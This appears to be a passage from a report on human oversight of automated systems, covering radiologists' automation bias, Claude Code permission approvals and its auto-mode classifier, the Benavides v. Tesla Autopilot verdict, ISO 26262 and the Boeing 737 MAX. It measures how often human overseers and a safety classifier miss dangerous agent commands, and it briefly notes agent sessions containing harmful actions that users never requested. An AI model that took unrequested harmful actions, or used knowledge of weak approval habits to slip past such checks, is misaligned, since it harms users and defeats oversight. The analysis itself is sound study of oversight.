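Tesla executives have said that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than human drivers. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, Reuters found in 2026 that Tesla's comparison included only crashes in which an airbag deployed for cars with the system, but all crashes, including minor ones, for everyone else.

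Suppose every car, Teslas included, has ten crashes per ten million miles, and an airbag deploys in two of those crashes. Tesla's method would count two crashes for its own cars and ten for the others, making Teslas look five times safer when they are no safer.

Reuters also objected that Tesla compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many newer safety features. Two senators have asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, whether it has evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data.

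None of this proves that supervised Teslas are dangerous. A fairer study would count the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road, ideally in the same model of car with the system on and off. It would still measure only how the car and driver perform together. A low residual risk could mean either that the car makes few errors or that drivers catch many of them, and a claimant arguing for a driver monitor needs to know which explanation is right.

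Researchers can do this kind of matching, at least for driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports from Waymo's driverless robotaxis to compare them with human drivers in the same areas and years. Because the human data covered only police-reported crashes, the study counted only Waymo incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. This result cannot support claims about supervised cars, because Waymo's safety on these trips did not depend on a driver catching its errors.

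### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments give a better estimate of the catch rate because researchers can choose which advice will be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

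| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is roughly a catch rate. It more than doubles with experience, but when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. The advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so the catch rate in a clinic could be lower. It could also be higher, because no patient's health depended on these answers and some wrong suggestions may have been only one step away from the correct rating, which should be harder to spot than a dose more than double the right amount.

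In a more recent trial, doctors trained to use AI still did worse when its advice contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of AI training. They were given six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained no errors scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the wrong advice lowered the average score on each by about 23 percentage points.

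MASAI, a much larger trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the usual one, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the AI-supported procedure found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual one, without producing more false alarms.

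MASAI did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. A laboratory experiment with planted errors shows what happens when the AI is wrong, while a trial like MASAI shows how patients fare overall with an AI that is usually right. A product could do well in the trial despite doing badly in the experiment. For the actual-overseer test, the trial is better evidence of the product's overall safety. The experiment is more useful for deciding whether a design that made radiologists trust the AI less would have saved more patients.

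### Developers who approve commands

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too.

An approval rate is informative only alongside a count of the dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and users reject 300, for an approval rate of 97%. The catch rate is 90% if the 300 include 18 of the dangerous requests, but only 5% if they include one.

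Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. At these rates, most people would also have approved the deletion of the live database in the invented example, where the developer had already approved forty commands that morning.

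Anthropic also ran the commands through the AI classifier that replaces the user's review in auto mode. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier missed the same command:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

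The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Apparently, the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognize. Adding a tester after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default when it published the study, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. Developers may be more careful with their own databases, though the testers knew that someone was evaluating them.

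Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

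Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) found that 16 programmers working on projects they knew well accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions. People evidently read plans and code more critically than permission requests. But these figures are not catch rates either, because people may reject a plan after changing their minds, and the code they accept can still contain faults.

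### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence on human-AI teams. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and includes only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports results in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine experiments with different scoring systems.

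On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. A maker defending its product will cite the first figure, since the obvious comparison is with a doctor who doesn't have the software. The second figure suggests that in many of these experiments there would have been fewer mistakes if the better of the two had worked alone.

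In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, although with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. Approving a dose or a command is a decision, while writing a program with an agent is closer to creation. A developer may therefore get good code from an agent and still judge its permission requests poorly.

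It mattered even more who was better at the task. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, in which the AI was equally accurate:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
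| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The bird figures also give a minimum catch rate. The AI was wrong in 27% of cases and the pair in 10%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, the pair was wrong in 31% of cases, more often than the AI alone, so people must have overruled correct answers in at least 4% of cases. The residual-risk formula leaves out the harm an overseer causes by overruling a correct answer.

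### What raises or lowers the catch rate

The hotel-review result suggests that as a product improves and overtakes its overseers, they get worse at telling which of its answers to reject. The experiments in the meta-analysis used systems from 2023 or earlier, and today's systems outperform people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, oversight will help most where the overseer has information the product lacks. For example, the overseer may see that a patient who supposedly weighs 154 kilograms is slim.

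Frequent approval requests also tire people. Another company page, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this "approval fatigue". A maker can reduce it by having the product ask only about actions that could do real damage, although the remaining requests may be the ones that are hard to judge.

Giving the overseer something to do may also help. Some cars let the driver make small steering adjustments without switching the system off. In a survey covered in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free in a nerve-racking situation. These are self-reports, and nobody has shown that these drivers catch more errors.

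The evidence that explanations help overseers catch errors is weaker than their popularity suggests. A NASA presentation argues that when automation shows how it works, people respond better to its failures because they already understand the situation. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. An explanation takes time to read, and it can make a wrong answer more persuasive. It should help most when it shows something the overseer can check quickly, such as the weight and unit the dosing program used.

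A maker can also divide the work so that the person and the AI each do the parts they are better at. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis tried this. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but could have been due to chance. MASAI did something similar on a large scale by using the AI's scores to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read.

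## The overseer's fault and the maker's share of the damages

The testers who approved dangerous commands and the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions missed errors that a careful person could have caught. When a miss like that injures somebody, the overseer may well be negligent, but the product can be defective too. American courts decide whether the negligence and the defect each caused the injury, and most then divide the damages.

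The fullest example with driver assistance is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which ended in a $243 million verdict in August 2025.

### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system at the time, which combined cruise control with automatic steering. Away from highways, Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62.

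The driver was on the phone to an airline when he dropped the phone and reached down to the floor for it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

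In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida reviewed the evidence before trial. McGee admitted that stopping at signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 miles an hour. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

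In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot switched off because he had not been paying attention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On his last trip he had received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout.

### The alleged defects

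The plaintiffs argued first that Autopilot should not have worked on Card Sound Road. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Tesla (2025) replied in a motion to overturn the verdict that more than 70 car models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac, restricted it to certain roads. The Cadillac was also designed for hands-free driving, unlike Autopilot.

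They also objected to the driver monitor, which detected hands on the wheel. McGee's hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. Tesla took this as proof that a better monitor would have made no difference. Bloom thought it was "precisely the problem", because a camera might have detected that a driver with his hands on the wheel was not watching the road. According to Tesla, only four cars had such cameras at the time.

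The third complaint was that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn McGee or brake. Tesla said the detection came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes. It also said a car that braked for objects outside its lane would brake for things that were not there too, and might be hit from behind.

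Florida juries have to judge a design by the technology available when the maker built the product. That makes the third complaint the hardest to sustain, since Tesla says the plaintiffs never identified a 2019 car that would have stopped. The other two are stronger because rival makers, though only a few, were already selling the alternatives.

### Would a safer design have prevented the crash?

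A defect is a *cause in fact* of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The claimant must show that this is more likely than not. If the chances are only even, a Florida judge has to rule for the maker.

With a supervised product, this means estimating what the overseer would have done if the design had been different. The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, conceded several points to Tesla on this, including that people used phones at the wheel long before Autopilot and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Cummings also agreed that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have been using his phone in a car without Autopilot.

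The district court let the claim go to a jury anyway. Bloom found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent, and did not require the plaintiffs to rule out every other possibility. One of Moore's proposals was to disable the steering feature for a week after three strikeouts, which could have kept it off that night. Tesla's current manual describes a similar one-week suspension.

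A suspension would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot, but he could still have reached for his phone. The IIHS study of Volvo drivers gives the plaintiffs general support, because those drivers used electronics more often with the system on. It can't show what McGee would have done that evening without Autopilot, and this seems the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case.

The more-likely-than-not rule can also leave a defect with nobody able to win a lawsuit over it. In the earlier example, a $4 million driver monitor would have cut ten crashes to four, so each of the ten victims could claim a 60% chance that it would have prevented their crash, which is enough. Suppose instead that it would have prevented only four of the ten. At $2 million a crash, it would still have saved $8 million, so leaving it out would still look like a design defect. But each victim's chance would now be 40%,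 and each would lose without further evidence about their own driver, such as a record of 23 strikeouts.

Under Florida law, an inadequate warning generally cannot be the cause of an injury if the user never read it, and Tesla says that McGee admitted he had not read the manual. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had made the manual hard to find by providing it only on the car's touchscreen, and that the alerts in the car were too weak to keep a driver attentive.

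### Superseding cause

A maker can escape liability for a defect that helped cause an injury if there was also a *superseding cause*, a later event so extraordinary that it would be unfair to hold the maker responsible for the result.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. It relied on an airplane accident case in which the pilot had done a careless pre-flight check. The appeals court in that case, applying Florida law, held that the airplane's design was not the cause. The Benavides plaintiffs answered that makers must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that only reliance on Autopilot that was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" would excuse Tesla. Bloom sided with the plaintiffs in part, holding that an injury can have several legal causes and that Tesla need not be the main one.

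An overseer's failure to notice an error will rarely be extraordinary enough to relieve the maker of liability. Makers ask for supervision because they expect errors, and the research on drivers makes lapses of attention easy to foresee. Tesla, for example, had recorded 23 such lapses by McGee.

Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. Over the previous three months, however, Tesla may have been better placed, because it could have designed the system to suspend a driver with that record. Who could most easily have prevented an accident may depend on how far back the court looks.

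### Failing to catch an error and causing the harm

McGee failed to watch the road and also pressed the accelerator. Tesla based much of its defense on his use of the accelerator, arguing that no car in existence would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the pedal.

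The override was only partial. Autopilot stayed on unless the driver pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way down, which McGee never did, and the car kept steering for him. The two sides disagreed about whether he had also disabled the automatic emergency brakes.

That disagreement also affected how relevant Tesla's crash tests were. Its expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 with their driver-assistance systems off, including in night runs at about 60 miles an hour toward the side of a parked Tahoe. This was a fair comparison if McGee had overridden Autopilot, but not if Autopilot was still fully working. Bloom admitted the night tests and left the jury to decide which was true. She excluded a daytime test at 25 miles an hour as too different from the crash.

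McGee contributed to the crash by pressing the accelerator, separately from his failure to catch the car's error. Suppose he had looked up 150 feet from the Tahoe, taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard. At 62 miles an hour, he would still have hit it at about 60, but at 45, the limit Autopilot had set, he would have hit it at about 31. Looking away let the car run the stop sign, and pressing the accelerator made the impact far worse. A jury could reasonably blame him more for doing both than for looking away alone. But the extra speed does not show that the driver monitor was good enough.

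In a 2026 crash in Texas, investigators found that the driver had floored the accelerator. If that caused the crash, there may have been no product error for the driver to catch, and better monitoring might not have helped. McGee's case is less clear because he set the speed while Autopilot steered.

The distinction also applies in medicine. A doctor who accepts the program's wrong recommendation of 2,310 milligrams has failed to catch an error, which lowers the catch rate. If a doctor instead replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong one, the error is the doctor's own and doesn't lower that rate.

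Courts need the product's records to tell these situations apart, and the maker usually holds them. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher later retrieved it. In its motion two months earlier, Tesla had denied any cover-up and said the plaintiffs' experts had all the relevant data.

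### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million and McGee's was $86.43 million. Dividing damages by share of fault is called *comparative fault*. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. Tesla's total was $242.57 million.

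There is no formula for setting McGee's share of the fault at 67%. Tesla argued that his share should have been much closer to 100%, and that the jury had overvalued the losses. Angulo's award, for example, was $70 million, though the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million. Tesla wanted the total cut to at most $69 million, which would have reduced its share to about $23 million.

McGee was not on trial; the plaintiffs had also sued him and settled for an undisclosed sum. If that sum was less than $86.43 million, Tesla does not have to make up the difference, because in Florida each party generally pays only its own share. The laws of some states and the European Union's directive can make a maker pay an innocent victim in full even when someone else was also at fault. If the cyclist hit by the car that missed the stop sign had losses of $900,000 and the split was the same, the maker would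 owe $297,000 in Florida, and the driver might be unable to pay the other $603,000.

### When the injured driver sues

Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, and the jury did not blame them. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla himself, his own fault could have reduced or defeated his claim.

States differ on how a claimant's own fault affects damages. California and New York use *pure* comparative fault, which reduces damages only by the claimant's percentage of the blame. Many other states use a *modified* version that gives nothing to a claimant who was mostly to blame. Texas is one of them, and Florida joined in 2023, after the Benavides suit had begun. A few states, including Alabama and North Carolina, still follow the older rule of *contributory negligence*, under which any negligence by the claimant can defeat the claim, though exceptions apply to some product cases.

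The table shows what an injured driver with losses of $1 million would receive from the maker if only the two of them were at fault:

| Driver's share of the fault | Pure comparative fault | Barred above 50% | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 51% | $490,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 67% | $330,000 | $0 | $0 |

In a state with a 50% bar, one percentage point can therefore cost the driver half a million dollars. Some states set the bar slightly lower, so a driver who is exactly half to blame also gets nothing. A driver assigned 67% of the blame, as McGee was, would receive nothing in any of these states, even though the jury had found the car defective.

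These rules especially favor makers of supervised products. The instructions make the driver responsible for catching errors, so nearly every crash involves some failure by the driver, and the maker only has to persuade the jury that the driver was more than half at fault. The maker therefore faces less risk of liability when a defect injures its own customers than when the same defect injures people outside the car.

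A court could avoid this by treating the driver's inattention as what the missing safety device should have guarded against. New Jersey's Supreme Court reasoned this way about John Bexiga, the punch-press operator. But many courts would probably rather reduce a driver's damages than ignore the driver's conduct, especially if the lapse lasted more than a moment.

Few driver-assistance cases reach a jury, and Condon and Krisher (2025), in *Tesla’s Autopilot trial will rule whether EV that killed a stargazing student*, called the Benavides trial rare. Tesla won two cases before California juries in 2023. According to Marquette University Law School, one involved a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. Because California uses pure comparative fault, a jury that found a defect and blamed the driver for 90% of the harm could still have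 made Tesla pay for the other 10%. Tesla settled another case just before trial, in which a driver named Huang had been playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier.

Marquette's article describes *Benavides* as the first of these cases with a third-party victim. That may have made the jurors more willing to find against Tesla, since none of the money would go to a careless driver. The plaintiffs also criticized Tesla's marketing. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said in closing arguments that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*.

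### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

Several groups filed briefs on Tesla's side in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other business associations, takes up the override argument, contending that ordinary consumers who were steering and accelerating would not have expected the car to take back control. It also warns that the verdict would turn makers into insurers against every misuse of their products. The associations argue that Tesla might have owed less if it had sold the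 car without driver assistance, and that the verdict therefore discourages companies from adding features that save lives.

The same worry arose in the emergency-braking example in the discussion of malfunctions, where it is a good one, but it is less convincing for Autopilot. The plaintiffs' theory was that Autopilot itself had made drivers less attentive, and a car without Autopilot would not have that problem. The evidence that such systems save lives is also weak, since IIHS found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes.

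Schreiber had already answered the argument about innovation in August 2025. According to Newsio's *Tesla asks for 243 million verdict to be tossed in fatal autopilot* (2025), he said the verdict was an indictment of Tesla's "reckless and unsafe development and deployment" of Autopilot, not of the autonomous vehicle industry. He also described the case as one of shared responsibility, which is how the jury treated it.

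Punitive damages make up most of the money at stake. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected a claim for punitive damages over an earlier Autopilot crash because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

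Florida also generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, and the parties dispute which figure to multiply. Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million and leaves the award intact. The Chamber of Commerce argues for multiplying only Tesla's share, which would give a limit of $127.71 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia take the same position if the court does not throw out the award entirely. The Chamber also argues that the U.S. Constitution may allow no more than a one-to-one ratio.

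| If the appeals court | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds the judgment | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| applies the limit to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| requires a one-to-one ratio | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| strikes out the punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
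| finds Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the limit depends on Tesla's share, the driver's fault counts twice, first by reducing the compensation Tesla owes and then by reducing the maximum punitive damages. The Chamber defends this by noting that a company 1% to blame for a $1 million loss could otherwise face $3 million in punitive damages on top of $10,000 in compensation. But punitive damages are supposed to reflect how badly the maker behaved, and McGee dropping his phone did not make Tesla's decisions about Autopilot any better or worse.

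The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), and the court appears not to have ruled by November. A Florida bill that would have limited makers' liability in such cases died in committee in March.

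## Safety standards and recalls that assume a human response

*Benavides* reached a jury six years after the crash. Engineers have to decide much earlier how far to rely on the driver, because the answer affects how carefully they build the car. Their standards let them count on drivers to respond before anyone has shown that drivers will. If drivers then fail to respond, the regulator may treat that failure as a defect in the car.

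### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering society, divides driving automation into six levels in a standard called J3016:

| Level | What the system does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or steps in briefly, as emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times |
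| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely without help | Nothing while the system is on |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

Level 2 is supervised driving. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are both level 2, as is the car that missed the stop sign. UNECE explains in its introduction to Regulation 171 that only systems at levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage, because only they can handle every situation reasonably expected in the conditions they are built for.

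A level describes how the maker has divided the driving between the driver and the system, and indicates little about how well the car drives. A car that can cross a city without help is still at Level 2 if its maker requires supervision, while a slow shuttle that handles one fixed route alone can be at Level 4. A maker can therefore keep improving a Level 2 system and leave the driver responsible, even as the improvements give the driver less reason to watch.

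### How ISO 26262 counts on the driver

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Early in a design, engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and rate each hazard on three scales. *Severity* (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt, and *exposure* (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. *Controllability* (C0 to C3) is how likely the driver, or someone else on the road, is to avoid the harm. The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. Hazards below A need only the maker's ordinary quality management.

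Suppose a fault freezes the driver-assistance computer just before a stop sign, and the car carries on at 30 miles an hour. It could kill a cyclist, so the severity is S3. Drivers meet stop signs on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4. Both ratings are the highest available, and the result now depends on the driver:

| Controllability | Drivers who can usually avoid harm | Result for this hazard | Target for random hardware faults |
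|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | ASIL D | Under 1 per 100 million hours |
| C2 | At least 90% | ASIL C | Under 1 per 10 million hours |
| C1 | At least 99% | ASIL B | Under 1 per 10 million hours (recommended) |

If the engineers decide that nearly every driver would press the brake, they rate the hazard C1, which lowers it from ASIL D to ASIL B even though the car and the fault are the same.

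The credit is reasonable if the rating is right. If a fault occurs once in 10 million hours and drivers catch it 99% of the time, it does harm once in a billion hours. If drivers catch it only 80% of the time, it does harm once in 50 million hours, twice as often as an ASIL D fault that just meets its target and that no driver catches. A mistaken C1 rating can therefore leave people worse off than if the engineers had ignored the driver.

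ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers foreseeable misuse and the limits of a system's intended performance, such as when a camera works as designed but still misses a faded sign. Under both standards, engineers consider whether the driver could control the hazard, which requires a good estimate of what drivers will do.

### What supports a controllability rating

Under ISO 26262, engineers assume a driver who is licensed, is not tired, and follows traffic rules. They must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the driver they start with resembles the overseer in the attentive-overseer test.

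Engineers can check a rating by putting volunteers in a car or simulator and triggering the malfunction. According to a note in the standard, 20 successful volunteers out of 20 are adequate support for C2. But that result shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 86% of drivers can cope, slightly short of the 90% that C2 requires. Showing 90% at the same confidence would take 29 volunteers without a failure, and showing the 99% required for C1 would take 299. The standard says a test for C1 may not be feasible because it would need so many people, so in practice a good deal depends on the engineers' judgment.

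The main weakness, which a bigger sample would not fix, is that volunteers in a test have usually had the system for only an hour or so and suspect that something is about to happen. The drivers in IIHS's studies became more distracted over weeks of ordinary use. The rating is also based on the share of drivers who can avoid the harm, whereas the catch rate is the share of errors they actually catch. Almost any driver can stop at a stop sign, but one who is looking at a shop window may miss it.

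Safety standards should give drivers some credit. If a wiper motor fails in the rain, nearly everyone slows down, and a maker that had to build every such part to ASIL D would charge more for cars that were hardly any safer. But driver assistance, unlike a wiper motor, can make drivers less attentive in the months before it fails, so engineers cannot apply a controllability rating from ordinary driving to a car that does most of the driving itself.

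### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the best-documented case of an assumed human response that failed. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, which was fairly simple flight-control software, not AI. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply into the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor was wrong.

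When Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, it assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement at once, pull back on the controls, correct the trim, and if necessary switch off the motor that was moving the tail. Federal guidance allowed it to assume that they would respond within about four seconds. On that basis Boeing classified the hazard in normal flight as "major". US guidance accepts a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. The assumption about pilots therefore raised the acceptable failure rate by a factor of up to 10,000. The "major" rating also let Boeing skip much of the analysis that might have exposed MCAS's dependence on one sensor.

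Boeing had some evidence to the contrary. A U.S. House committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

Besides a moving trim wheel, real crews faced a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude, all caused by the same faulty sensor. MCAS kept reactivating, and the captain of the Lion Air flight countered it more than 20 times before the plane crashed. Investigators know of three flights on which a bad sensor triggered MCAS. The crew recovered on only one, the Lion Air plane's previous flight, when a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would catch the error, but one recovery in three is hard to reconcile with a rating that assumed they would.

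A warning also failed to prevent a second crash. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and after the first crash it sent airlines a bulletin on how to respond. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the trim motor, as the bulletin advised, but they were flying too fast to move the trim by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, published seven recommendations in September 2019. It found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure and all the alerts that came with it. The board asked the Federal Aviation Administration to have Boeing reassess the plane with those alerts included, and to make other manufacturers check similar assumptions about their own aircraft. It also asked the agency to work with human-factors experts to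 develop better methods for testing how pilots will respond. Boeing later changed both the software and the training. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high.

Airline pilots train for emergencies in simulators and fly with a colleague beside them. Drivers have neither advantage, so a carmaker that assumes they will respond promptly needs at least as much evidence as Boeing did.

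### Defects under the US vehicle safety law

The federal vehicle safety statute hardly defines "defect". It says the word includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material, and otherwise relies on the idea of unreasonable risk. Most of the detail comes from cases the government brought against General Motors in the 1970s.

The most useful recall case for driver assistance is about truck wheels. Wheels on some GM pickups were breaking, and the company blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with heavy camper bodies. In 1975 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. The court counted failures caused by "ordinary abuse", meaning owner abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, but not failures from ordinary wear. The government did not have to find the engineering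 flaw behind the failures. GM could defend itself by showing that owners had abused their trucks in ways it could not reasonably have foreseen.

A second case, in 1977, concerned a steering part that broke in old Cadillacs. GM pointed out that most failures happened at low speed, often while parking, and had injured few people. The court still found the risk unreasonable because a driver who suddenly can't steer may be helpless.

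Looking away from the road could well count as ordinary abuse. The comparison with the wheels isn't exact, since overloading broke the wheel, while inattention leaves the camera unchanged and removes the safeguard against its errors. But a maker whose safety case relies on the driver can't easily argue that the driver's lapses have nothing to do with the vehicle.

In a September 2016 enforcement bulletin, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not adequately allow for foreseeable moments when a distracted driver has to take it back. The bulletin is guidance and does not bind a court. But NHTSA used it to tell manufacturers, seven years before the Autopilot recall, that it would consider how real drivers behave when judging their systems.

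### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because the data were poor or another driver was at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or to hit less hard | 211 |
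| Car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| Car left the road after the driver switched off the steering without meaning to | 111 |

In 59 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. Under the attentive-overseer test, this would help Tesla, because it indicates that a driver who followed the manual could have responded. But NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's driver monitoring was too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. Other companies' Level 2 systems better matched their monitoring to how freely drivers could use them.

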